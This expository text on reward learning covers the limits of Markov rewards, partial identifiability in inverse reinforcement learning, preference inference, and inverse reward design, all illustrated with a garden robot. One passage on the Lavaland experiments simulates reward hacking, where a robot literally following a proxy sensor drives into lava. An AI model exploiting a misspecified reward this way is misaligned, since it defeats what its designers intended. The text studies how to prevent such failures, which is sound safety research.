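Even the full table of 40,000 entries cannot express some tasks. Abel and colleagues prove this with an example of two states and two actions. In a version for Alice's garden, the robot travels back and forth between a north gate and a south gate, and on each visit it sets the gate open or closed. Alice wants exactly one gate to be open and doesn't care which. The state records only where the robot is.

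A policy chooses one setting for each gate, so there are four policies. The robot's route is the same under all of them. Let N(open) be the total discounted reward from all its visits to the north gate if it always opens that gate, and define the other three totals in the same way. The two acceptable policies are then worth

N(open) + S(closed) and N(closed) + S(open),

while opening both gates is worth N(open) + S(open), and closing both is worth N(closed) + S(closed). The first pair and the second pair add up to the same total. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both be worth more than the unacceptable ones. If they are both optimal, so are the other two.

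The same limitation appears in randomly generated cases. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and nearly every setting produced some sets that no Markov reward function could express. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function for a given environment or determines that none exists.

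A designer who wants one particular policy does not have this problem. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any policy that involves no chance and depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markov reward function. A reward of 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else is enough. They still require a reward function to rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one, and Alice cares which of the others the robot ends up with.

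Abel and colleagues prove that a task may have a reward function that works in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. For example, if the task is to press the left of the supervisor's two switches and the reward depends only on the end state, reversing the wiring reverses which end state has to score higher.

### Five conditions for a reward function

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, according to which every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to establish exactly when this is true. They begin with somebody's preferences between options, where an option is a probability distribution over histories. A Markov reward function can represent the preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

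1. Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
3. Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
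5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two options multiplies the difference in value between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on t.

The first four are the classic axioms of expected utility theory. They guarantee that a function u gives each history a value, and the reward for a step can then be the amount by which it changes u. Such a reward may depend on everything that has happened before. The fifth axiom removes this dependence, so that

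u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where h is the rest of the history. A proof of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, is available.

The person who was torn between poverty in a democracy and security without political freedoms violates the first axiom. Alice's wish about the gates violates the fifth. She prefers the robot to close the south gate after it has opened the north gate, but to open the south gate after it has closed the north one. The first step reverses her preference about the second, but multiplying a difference by a number from 0 to 1 never reverses its sign.

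Bowling and colleagues credit later work by Abel's group with the simple repair of enlarging the state. If the state records whether each gate is open, Alice can give a reward of 1 for every step on which exactly one gate is open. Suppose the robot starts at the north gate with both gates closed, and γ is 0.8. The two acceptable policies then earn 5 and 4, and the other two earn 1 and 0. Bowling and colleagues allow the reward to depend on what the designer observes, so the robot doesn't have to see both gates if Alice can see them from her window.

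This reply works well for the gates, where the missing fact is obvious once pointed out. But it also changes the meaning of the hypothesis. If the designer can always expand the state to include whatever a goal depends on, the fifth axiom puts little constraint on goals and mainly tests how well the designer chose the state. The other four axioms are harder to repair this way.

Independence fails, for instance, when a goal includes a limit on an average. Suppose Alice wants her robot to do as much work as possible while causing no more than one unit of lawn damage on average.

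| Option | Work | Damage | Work if mixed equally with C | Damage if mixed equally with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 5.5 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

She prefers A to B because B exceeds the limit. Once she mixes each with C, both mixtures are within the limit and the one with B does more work, so her preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues conclude that goals with such constraints do not always fit their account of a rational goal. One could equally conclude that the account is too narrow, because limits on average damage or risk are common in engineering.

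### Risk, fairness and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate examine three kinds of task that designers might well want, one of which requires caution. Given a choice between a certain 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing, an agent that maximises its average return takes the gamble, because it averages 5.5. Economists usually model a more cautious person by applying a curve to the amounts. If the curve is the square root, the certain 5 has a value of 2.24 and the gamble averages only 1.66.

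Skalse and Abate prove that a designer cannot build the curve into a Markov reward function if γ is at least 0.5. If two reward functions put all possible trajectories in the same order, the return from one is the return from the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Neither operation makes an agent more cautious. The curve cannot be built in because a cautious agent's choices depend on what it already has. Someone with the same square-root curve who already had 100 would take the gamble, because the average square root of her total would be 10.27, compared with 10.25 for the certain 5. A state that omits her running total cannot reflect this, but adding the total to the state solves the problem.

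Fairness between people causes a similar difficulty. Suppose one route gives Alice 1 and her neighbour 0, while another does the reverse. A designer who wants to maximise the average return of whoever does worse should have the robot toss a coin, so that each person gets 0.5 on average. But under any weighted sum of their rewards, the coin toss scores midway between the two routes, so it can never rank above both. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward function can combine several rewards only as a weighted sum, a result they compare to Harsanyi's theorem. Such a function therefore cannot express rules like "satisfy the first objective fully before considering the second", except in trivial cases.

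The third kind of task concerns what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. An example is "always be able to return to the start". Alice might want this for her robot, since it would rule out lava, deep holes and other traps without naming them. In any one environment, she can list the states the robot can't return from and penalise them. But the list differs between environments, and Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward function expresses such a task in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. A function that also took the environment's rules as input could express it.

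Other researchers have developed learning algorithms for some tasks of each of the three kinds, so a designer does not have to express every task as a single Markov reward function. Most methods for learning a reward from human data still assume one, and Skalse and Abate warn that often none of the candidates these methods consider will be correct.

Adding more facts to the state lets a reward function express many of these goals, but it also enlarges the space of candidates. On the 10 × 10 grid, recording whether each of two gates is open raises the number of states from 100 to 400 and the number of table entries from 40,000 to 640,000. Alice would also have to know which facts her preferences depend on, and she never thought of lava. An algorithm could include every fact it can measure, but it would then have to choose among many more candidates with no more evidence.

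## Which candidates the evidence can tell apart

Suppose Alice steers her robot around the garden by remote control while an observer tries to work out her reward function from her choices. Researchers call this task inverse reinforcement learning, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first stated it formally in 2000. If the observer assumes only that Alice never makes a mistake, no number of demonstrations can rule out the useless reward function that gives 0 for everything, because that function makes every behaviour optimal, including hers.

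A slightly stronger assumption rules out this candidate. If Alice sometimes takes each of the moves that are equally good, then with a reward of 0 everywhere she would sometimes make every possible move, so the candidate is ruled out once she consistently avoids the grass. It is also ruled out if her choices are noisy-rational, because with a reward of 0 everywhere she would make every move equally often. But other wrong candidates can fit even unlimited data, and the true reward function is then only partially identifiable. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which candidates remain for several kinds of evidence.

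### Changes that make no difference

Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For example, suppose the robot can get from a shed to the target either straight across the lawn or by a path, from which it can also turn back. Let the potential be 1 for the shed and 5 for the path. The target's potential must be 0 because the run ends there. With γ = 0.8, the rewards change as follows.

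| Move | Old reward | Shaping term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| shed to path | 0.1 | 0.8 × 5 − 1 = 3 | 3.1 |
| shed to target, across the lawn | 0.6 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −0.4 |
| path to target | 1 | 0 − 5 = −5 | −4 |
| path back to shed | 0 | 0.8 × 1 − 5 = −4.2 | −4.2 |

All four rewards are different, and the new function seems to penalize reaching the target, but the robot behaves the same. With the old rewards, the path route is worth 0.1 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9 and the lawn route 0.6. With the new ones, they are worth 3.1 − 0.8 × 4 = −0.1 and −0.4. In both cases the path is better than the lawn by 0.3, and once the robot is on the path, going on to the target is better than turning back by 0.28. The bonus for entering a state cancels the penalty for leaving it one step later, so shaping lowers the return of every route from the shed by the same amount, the shed's potential.

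Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Doubling the old rewards makes the two routes worth 1.8 and 1.2, and the path is still worth more.

When an action can have several results, redistribution over next states changes the rewards for the individual results but keeps their average the same. Suppose the robot drives along the icy bank of a pond and has a 10 per cent chance of slipping in. Alice gives 0 for staying on the bank and −10 for slipping, an average of −1. A function that gives −2 for staying on the bank and +8 for slipping also averages −1, so in this garden it leads to the same behaviour, although it rewards falling into the pond. Redistribution can also give an impossible move any reward.

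Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into the other. A looser equivalence requires only that the two functions have the same best policies. Lowering the reward for crossing the lawn from 0.6 to −100 keeps the path route best, but it changes how the lawn route compares with wandering back and forth forever. That matters if the trained robot doesn't follow the best policy.

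### Matching the evidence to its use

Skalse and colleagues provide a general test of whether some kind of evidence is good enough for a given purpose. The evidence sorts the candidates into groups, with two candidates in the same group if they would produce exactly the same data. The purpose sorts them too, with two candidates in the same group if the designer could use either one and get the same result. The evidence is sufficient if any two candidates that it cannot separate are interchangeable for the purpose. In symbols, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂,

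f(R₁) = f(R₂) must imply g(R₁) = g(R₂),

where f(R) is the data that R would produce and g(R) is what the designer wants to compute from R, such as the best policy.

In the six-cell grid, for example, suppose the observer knows all of Alice's weights except the one on grass, and has four candidates for it. One garden has no lava, and the other has lava, weighted −10, in the middle of the top row. If Alice steers perfectly, she does the following:

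| Weight on grass | Garden without lava | Garden with lava |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | takes the detour | shuttles on dirt forever |
| −0.2 | takes the detour | crosses the grass to the target |
| 0.1 | crosses the grass to the target | crosses the grass to the target |
| 0.4 | drives on and off the grass forever | drives on and off the grass forever |

As before, watching her in the garden without lava cannot separate −0.5 from −0.2, but this does harm only if the robot will also work in the garden with lava. Watching her only in the garden with lava cannot separate −0.2 from 0.1. Watching her in both gardens separates all four candidates. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, combining two sources leaves less ambiguity than either does alone if each can separate some candidates that the other cannot.

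### What demonstrations and comparisons settle

Perfect demonstrations that include every equally good move show which moves are best, but not how bad the others are. An observer who sees Alice take the path from the shed every time cannot tell whether she values the lawn route at 0.6 or at −100. Such demonstrations are enough to find the best policy in the same environment, but except in the very smallest environments, they do not always determine how the other policies rank.

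An imperfect demonstrator can reveal more. If Alice is noisy-rational with β = 10, she takes the path 95 per cent of the time when the lawn route is worth 0.6, and 99.97 per cent of the time when it is worth 0.1. An observer who knows β can calculate the difference in value between the routes from how often she chooses each one. With unlimited data on noisy behaviour, the observer can determine the reward function up to shaping and redistribution, which is enough to rank all policies in that environment.

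In a comparison, someone sees two trajectories and says which is better. Researchers usually model her answer as a noisy-rational choice too. The table lists several kinds of evidence and what each cannot determine about the reward function, even with unlimited data and a correct model of the person.

| Evidence | What it leaves open | Enough for the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
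| Perfect behaviour, with every best move shown | any change that keeps the same moves best | yes |
| Noisy behaviour | shaping and redistribution | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | shaping with the same potential at every starting state; rewards for moves the agent can never reach | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of any pieces of runs | rewards for impossible moves | yes |
| Error-free comparisons of any pieces of runs | at least positive scaling, and in some environments much more | not always |

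Comparing pieces of runs reveals so much because a person can compare a single move with an empty piece, which has a return of 0. The move's exact reward can then be calculated from how often she prefers it.

A person who never errs provides less information about her rewards than one who does. Suppose she ranks three outcomes without error as A, B, C. Rewards of 10, 6 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 10, 1 and 0, but B for certain is better than an even chance of A or C, which averages 5, only under the first set. The size of the gaps between rewards can't be inferred from an error-free ranking, but it can be inferred from the rate of errors. Comparisons between gambles would also reveal it, even without errors.

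Noise helps only if people make errors in precisely the way the model assumes, and Skalse and colleagues point out that many other kinds of error would not reveal the gaps. Learning from noise also takes a lot of data, since telling a 99.97 per cent preference from a 99.99 per cent one would require tens of thousands of choices.

### Why a learned function can fail elsewhere

Most entries in the table's last column are "yes" only because the robot stays in the same environment. In the garden with the icy pond, Alice's function and the one that rewards slipping give the same average, −1. If the chance of slipping rises to 20 per cent, hers gives −2 and the other gives 0. At 50 per cent, hers gives −5 and the other gives +3, so a robot with the wrong function may seek out the bank.

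The change in the environment can be tiny. Rewards of −21 for staying on the bank and +179 for slipping also average −1 when the chance of slipping is 10 per cent. At 11 per cent they average +1, while Alice's function averages −1.1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the chances differ at all between two environments, then for any average we pick, some function equivalent to the true one in the first environment has that average in the second.

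Changing the discount factor causes a similar failure. At γ = 0.9, the original rewards for the shed make the path route worth 1 and the lawn route 0.6. With the shaped rewards from the table, which were calculated for γ = 0.8, the path route is worth 3.1 − 0.9 × 4 = −0.5 and the lawn route −0.4, so the robot drives across the lawn.

These are worst cases. A prior that favoured small rewards would make a reward of +179 for falling into a pond very unlikely. Redistribution also becomes impossible if the reward can depend only on the current state, or on the state and the action. But this restriction could exclude the true function.

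### Teaching in several environments

Even with such a restriction, one environment may not be enough. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies linear reward functions whose features depend on the state and the action. Suppose the gravel in Alice's garden is always wet and nothing else is. Every run then has the same total for gravel as for wetness, so her feedback can reveal only the sum of the two weights. If the true weights are −0.3 for gravel and 0 for wetness, then 5 and −5.3 fit her feedback just as well. In a garden with dry gravel, a robot using the second pair would seek out the gravel.

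Larian and colleagues prove the general version. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, feedback can constrain the weights only through differences between the feature totals of runs. If a second environment allows a kind of difference that no runs in the first can produce, some wrong weights fit all possible feedback from the first environment but conflict with feedback from the second.

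They then tested how well a teacher could do by choosing both the environments and the feedback. They built 50 small grid worlds and 50 grids with lava, and set aside 10 of each for testing. In the lava grids, the true weights were −1 for distance from the goal, −8 for being on lava, −2 for being next to it and −0.05 for each step. The teacher could use four kinds of feedback:

- a demonstration of the best behaviour;
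- a comparison of two runs;
- a correction, which replaces the robot's run with a better one from the same starting point;
- an emergency stop, which implies that halting was better than carrying on.

An algorithm first picked the environments whose feedback would rule out the most candidates, then picked the most useful pieces of feedback within them. On held-out grid worlds, regret was zero with every kind of feedback, and on the lava grids it was near zero. The same amount of feedback drawn at random led to higher regret in every case. Over all 50 lava layouts, including those used for teaching, average regret was 0.000 with demonstrations, comparisons or corrections, and 0.188 with emergency stops. In the lava grids, the algorithm used an average of only 5.5 environments for demonstrations and 12 for emergency stops.

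How much each kind of feedback reveals depends on how many items the teacher can provide. On one small grid, demonstrations narrowed the possible weights most for every number of items from 1 to 20, though by 15 to 20 items comparisons narrowed them almost as much. A single demonstration shows that each move in it was at least as good as every alternative, while one comparison concerns only two runs. With unlimited data, comparisons narrow the weights most because they can also rank two bad runs, which demonstrations of the best behaviour never do. An emergency stop concerns only what happens along one run, so more stops soon add little.

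An exception was random feedback in the lava grids, where emergency stops did better than comparisons. This was because people would stop a robot just before it entered lava, whereas two randomly chosen runs rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

The experiment shows how few environments can be enough when the lessons are well chosen. It doesn't give Alice a way to choose them, because the algorithm selects lessons using the true weights. The experiment also assumes that the teacher never makes a mistake and that the robot knows this.

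### Opposite wishes, same behaviour

All these results assume that the observer knows how Alice's choices depend on her reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who has to infer that too. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) explains the person's behaviour if p(R) is the policy the observer sees.

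If the planner is unrestricted, every reward function fits every policy, because the planner could produce that policy whatever the reward function is. So whatever an AI system does on a person's behalf, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

No amount of observation can rule out the explanation that Alice's rewards are all reversed and she always picks the lowest value. Suppose she takes the detour on the original six-cell grid. The natural explanation is that she values the detour at 0.756 and the grass route at 0.6, and picks the highest value. Under the reversed explanation, the routes are worth −0.756 and −0.6, and she picks the lowest value. Both explanations predict the detour here, and they make the same predictions in every other garden. But a robot that adopted the reversed rewards and maximized them would head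 for the lava.

The noisy-rational model has the same problem because its predictions depend only on the product β × V. Changing the sign of both β and V leaves the product unchanged, so someone who tends to get what she wants looks exactly like someone who wants the opposite and tends to defeat herself.

When explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Turning the natural explanation into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so the two programs are almost the same length.

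Other bad explanations may be even shorter than the natural one. For instance, Alice might want nothing and follow a fixed set of habits. Or she might want to do exactly what she does at each moment, so if she steers into the pond, she wanted to. A program for either explanation can be just her policy and a few extra lines. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because every explanation has to reproduce the policy.

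A realistic account of Alice also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An accurate planner would have to include the strength of this bias and the reason it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such details make the realistic account longer than the bad ones.

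The simplicity argument about exact opposites is stronger than the one about realistic accounts, because it needs only a programming language in which a minus sign is short. The claim that a realistic account must be longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational. Someone could also invent a language in which the right explanation is short, but they would have to know the right explanation to choose that language.

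### Assumptions that can settle it

People infer each other's wishes all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observing behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope a small number will be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data.

Some of the assumptions can be weak. Assuming that Alice does better than chance at getting what she wants rules out the exact opposite explanation, in which she does worse than chance. It doesn't rule out the explanation that she always wanted to do exactly what she did. To rule that out, the observer might assume that her wishes stay much the same from one situation to the next, or that people sometimes make mistakes. The noisy-rational model with a positive β is a much stronger assumption. It rules out all these explanations, but it is wrong about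 people whose mistakes follow a pattern.

Other kinds of feedback, such as Alice saying that she hates lava, can't rule out the opposite explanation on their own. Talking is also behaviour, and in the opposite explanation she says the reverse of what she wants. The same is true of a correction, an emergency stop or a proxy reward function she wrote. An observer who assumes that people's statements about their wishes are mostly true can reject the opposite explanation after one sentence. Such feedback is valuable because this assumption is so plausible.

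A better model of the person can also drop the assumption that she already knows how to get what she wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still learning this, such as a viewer who tries many kinds of film before discovering she likes thrillers best. The observer sees her choices but not how much she enjoys each film.

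They compare two assumptions about how she learns. The first is only that her average loss from choosing worse films shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn what she likes best simply by predicting, at each step, that she values only the last film she chose. The total loss from following these predictions is at most slightly more than her own. But no method can reliably recover how much she values the other films. If she settles on thrillers, her choices need not show whether comedies came a close second.

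The second assumption is that her estimates of the rewards approach the true ones and that she makes noisy-rational choices based on those estimates. The observer can then infer the differences between the rewards from how often she picks each option. Suppose β = 1 and in the long run she chooses thrillers 60 per cent of the time, comedies 30 per cent and westerns 10 per cent. Thrillers must then be worth ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.69 more than comedies, and comedies ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10 more than westerns. Her early experiments distort these frequencies, but their effect fades.

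Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove these results mathematically rather than testing them on people. Both models allow for a long period of bad choices, which a standard method could wrongly attribute to strange tastes. But they assume that she eventually learns what is good for her by her own standards, so they still need a normative assumption.

### When the model of the person is wrong

No simple model describes people exactly, so it matters which errors in the model do serious damage. Skalse and Abate find that some errors are harmless. If the observer is wrong about β in the noisy-rational model, the inferred rewards are off only by a positive constant factor, so the ranking of policies stays correct.

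An observer who needs only the best policy can be wrong about much more. The noisy-rational model still leads to the right best policy, whatever the exact pattern of the person's mistakes, as long as she makes every possible move at least occasionally and the best moves most often. A model that assumes she never makes a mistake leaves no room for error of any kind.

Errors about how Alice discounts the future are more harmful. Suppose she is impatient, with γ = 0.5, and can take a reward of 0.6 now or wait one step for a reward of 1. The later reward is worth only 0.5 to her, so she takes the 0.6. An observer who assumes that γ = 0.8 will conclude that the later reward is below 0.75, when it is actually 1. Skalse and Abate prove that even a very small error in γ can lead to a badly wrong reward function. This is a concern because many studies of human behaviour suggest that people's discount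 factor isn't constant, although the standard models assume it is.

The same is true when the observer is wrong about how the person thinks the world works. The supervisor who was mistaken about the two switches would press the left one, expecting the safe result. An observer who assumes she knows the wiring will infer she wants the unsafe result. Skalse and Abate also show that even a small difference between the environment the observer's model assumes and the one the person bases her choices on removes any general guarantee.

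Finally, a small error in measuring behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose that β = 1 and Alice values one route at 0.001 more than another. She chooses it 50.025 per cent of the time, and would choose it 49.975 per cent of the time if her preference were reversed, so an error of 0.05 percentage points is enough to make one preference look like the other. As Skalse and Abate acknowledge, the proof of their general result relies on reward functions that are close to zero everywhere, which real people are unlikely to have. An observer could exclude these by assuming that Alice cares at least a certain amount about what happens.

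The theorems about discounting and mistaken beliefs also describe worst cases. A nearly correct model of a person is therefore not guaranteed to lead to a nearly correct reward function, but improving the model can still help. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models led to smaller ones.

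## Inferring the true reward from the one the designer wrote

Writing a reward function is behaviour, just as steering a route is, so an observer can treat the function Alice writes as evidence about her true reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this inference inverse reward design. The observer starts from the function she wrote, called the proxy, and the environment she wrote it for, and works out a probability for each candidate true reward function.

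The method uses a noisy-rational model of the designer, in which she is more likely to write a proxy the more true reward it earns in the environment she had in mind. Her proxy is therefore evidence about how to behave in a garden of grass and dirt. She gave lava a weight of 0 only because she wasn't thinking about it, so the robot has no more reason to believe the true weight is 0 than to believe it is −5.

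Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the way people interpret speech. A listener who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. The robot likewise has to consider which other proxies Alice could have written. In full, the model is

P(proxy | r*) = exp(β × V(proxy, r*)) / Z(r*),

where V(proxy, r*) is the value that the candidate r* gives to the resulting behaviour in the original environment. Z(r*) is the normalising constant, which is the sum of exp(β × V) over every proxy she could have chosen. Bayes' rule then combines this probability with the prior.

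### Three candidates and two routes

Suppose Alice designs the reward for a garden with two routes to the target, one over six cells of dirt and the other over three cells of grass. Since both routes reach the target and there is no discounting, only the cells on the way matter. The robot considers three equally likely candidates for the true weights. Alice has two proxies to choose from, and she picks the one that leads to the dirt route over the one that leads to the grass route, with β equal to 1.

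| Candidate | Dirt | Grass | Lava | Value of dirt route | Value of grass route | Chance she picks the dirt proxy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −3 | −5 | −6 | −9 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| B | −1 | −3 | 0 | −6 | −9 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 0 | −6 | −3 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

For A, the chance is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁹), or 0.95. For C, it is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻³), or 0.05. The dirt route is worth −6 under all three candidates, so they differ only in the normalising constant, which depends on the value of the route Alice gave up. Under C, she gave up a route worth 3 more, which makes her choice e³ (about 20) times less likely than under A or B.

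A and B give the same value to every route in the garden, so the evidence cannot distinguish them. The probability of A rises from 33 to 49 per cent only because C has become unlikely. A and B would remain equally probable however many more proxies the designer wrote for the same garden.

The robot also has to know which garden Alice had in mind. Suppose it wrongly believes that she tested her proxy in a garden with a third route, which crosses two cells of dirt and one of lava, and that the proxy would have selected that route. If she also had a proxy for each of the other two routes, the probability of A falls to 13 per cent, because the robot mistakes her oversight for a deliberate judgement about lava.

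In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Hadfield-Menell described two ways to establish the original environment. It can be the set of situations in which the developers tested the system, which they have on record. It can also be the environment the designer imagined, which the robot has to estimate, much as a good employee works out what situation an instruction was meant for. He added that the model leaves out some information, because developers often choose test environments to convey what matters to them, for example by including a pond in a test garden to show the robot that ponds are relevant.

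### What the normalising constant costs

With two proxies, the normalising constant has two terms. In a realistic problem, the designer can choose from a huge or infinite set of proxies, and each one adds a term. To calculate each term, the program has to solve a planning problem to find out how the robot would behave under that proxy.

A program can plan once for each proxy and reuse the results for every candidate, but the arithmetic still grows with the number of candidate-proxy pairs. When Mindermann and colleagues ran inverse reward design exactly for a comparison, they cut the true reward space from a million functions to 10,000 and used the same 10,000 as proxies, which still left 100 million pairs.

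Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. The first draws a random sample of proxies, plans with each and adds up their terms. They found that it helped to add a term for the robot's behaviour when it maximises the candidate itself. The example suggests why. Suppose the sample contains only one proxy, which leads to the dirt route. The sum then leaves out the grass route, so Alice's choice looks equally natural under all three candidates, and each keeps a probability of one third. Adding each candidate's own best route restores the grass route for C, whose probability falls to about 5 per cent.

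The second approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over routes:

Z(r*) ≈ (sum over all routes ξ of exp(r*(ξ)))^β.

This turns the problem into a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out how it would have behaved in the original environment under the proxy, then infers Alice's reward function as if she had demonstrated that behaviour β times. The more reliable it assumes her to be as a designer, the larger β is.

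In the example, the second approximation is exact because each route has one proxy. If nine out of ten proxies led to the grass route and Alice chose the tenth, her choice would be stronger evidence against C, and the exact probability of C would be 0.4 per cent. The approximation would still give 2 per cent, because it ignores how many proxies lead to each route.

### Average or worst case

The robot now enters a new garden, where it can follow the same path over six cells of dirt or take a shortcut over two cells of dirt and one of lava.

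| Route | Value under A | Value under B | Value under C | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut over lava | −7 | −2 | −2 | −4.4 | −7 |
| Six cells of dirt | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

A robot that maximises the average takes the shortcut, and one that maximises the worst case stays on the dirt. Maximising the average is the same as planning with a single reward function whose weights are the averages of the candidates' weights, here about −2.4 for lava, so the robot ignores its uncertainty about how bad lava is. Ratner and colleagues acknowledge this but plan with the average for simplicity. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that in practice planning with the average leads to much the same behaviour as following the proxy literally, because terrain that the designer never considered keeps its average prior value.

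Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objected that under the standard theory of rational choice, an agent should maximise the average. The average favours the shortcut here partly because it scores only 1 point worse than the detour under A. If A scored lava at −50, the shortcut would average about −26, and a robot that maximised the average would avoid it too. So one could keep the usual rule and choose a prior that gives more weight to reward functions with large penalties for disasters.

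Hadfield-Menell accepted that this could work, but defended risk aversion as a way to allow for catastrophic failures without describing them precisely in the prior. Filan pointed out that making extreme values more likely would not be enough if the prior made extremely good and extremely bad terrain equally likely, since the two would cancel out in the average. The designer has to build the assumption that surprises tend to be bad into either the prior or the planning rule, and nothing in her proxy supports that assumption.

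### The reference point

Hadfield-Menell's first worst-case planner failed completely, and it took him a long time to find out why. Alice's choice of proxy depends only on the differences in value between routes, so subtracting 10 from every route's value under B and C changes none of the probabilities in the example. But the shortcut is then worth −12 under B and C and the dirt route −16, while under A they are still worth −7 and −6. The shortcut now has the better worst case, so the robot drives over the lava.

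Evidence about Alice's choices cannot determine these constants, and a program that samples candidates sets them more or less arbitrarily. They don't change how routes compare on the usual average, because they add the same amount to every route. But the worst case can depend more on the constants than on anything the robot has learned.

The solution is to pick a reference point, a state or course of behaviour that is worth 0 under every candidate, and to measure everything else relative to it. The constants then cancel out, but the choice of reference point affects what the robot does:

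| Reference point | Worst case for shortcut | Worst case for dirt route | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| dirt route | −1 | 0 | dirt route |
| shortcut | 0 | −4 | shortcut |

In both cases the robot sticks to the reference route, and would leave it only for a route that was better under every candidate reward function. The reference point is therefore a fallback for when the robot is uncertain. Hadfield-Menell concluded that if designers want a system to act differently when it doesn't know what to do, they must specify what it should do then.

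He and his co-authors tried three reference points. If the reference is the robot's starting state, the robot tends to stay put when it is very uncertain. If the reference is its behaviour in the training environment, the robot tries to find something similar in the new one, which in the example means six cells of dirt. The third option compares a route with all the others available. The second worked best in their tests, probably because the new maps were similar to the training maps. They expected the best choice to depend on the situation. Staying put, for example, would be a poor fallback for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

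The planner can also look for the worst case in two ways. It can pick the worst candidate for the whole route, or the worst candidate for each step separately. Suppose a shortcut crosses a cell of lava and a cell of mud, and the robot has sampled only two candidates. One scores lava at −5 and mud at 0, and the other does the reverse. The shortcut's worst case is −5 by the first method and −10 by the second. If a safe detour scores −7, the robot takes the shortcut under the first method and the detour under the second.

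The step-by-step method is more pessimistic because it combines penalties from different candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless found it substantially more reliable at avoiding lava. They suspect this is because their robot uses a limited sample of candidates. The step-by-step method can work if one candidate in the sample penalises lava and another penalises mud, whereas the whole-route method needs a single candidate that penalises both. The whole-route method is also harder to compute, because ordinary planning methods need a separate reward for each step, and the worst case for a whole route can't be broken down that way.

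### The Lavaland experiments

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the complete method on grid maps they called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. The researchers compared a robot that took the proxy literally with robots that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning, one for each approximation of the normalising constant, and measured the share of runs in which each robot entered lava.

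In the first of four versions of the task, the robot had an indicator for each terrain, including lava, but nothing in training showed what lava was worth. The second version simulated reward hacking. The robot had two sensors that agreed throughout training, but in the test maps one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A literal robot whose proxy relied on the second sensor could head for the lava. The other robots could infer that a proxy relying on either sensor would have worked equally well in training, so they preferred a target that both sensors recognised.

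The other two versions hid the terrain types. The robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn at random from a distribution that depended on the terrain, and had no indicator for lava. The intended rewards for the target, dirt and grass were the same as on the six-cell grid. In the third version, the researchers fitted a linear reward function to the raw numbers from 1,000 examples of those three terrains. In the fourth, they trained a classifier to sort cells into the three terrains and attached the rewards to its output.

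Inverse reward design reduced the share of runs that entered lava in the first two versions, and the version with raw numbers had similar results. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chart these shares without stating the exact values. In the raw-number version, the robot avoided lava without any concept of it, because many reward functions fitted the training behaviour and some of them gave lava's unfamiliar numbers very low scores.

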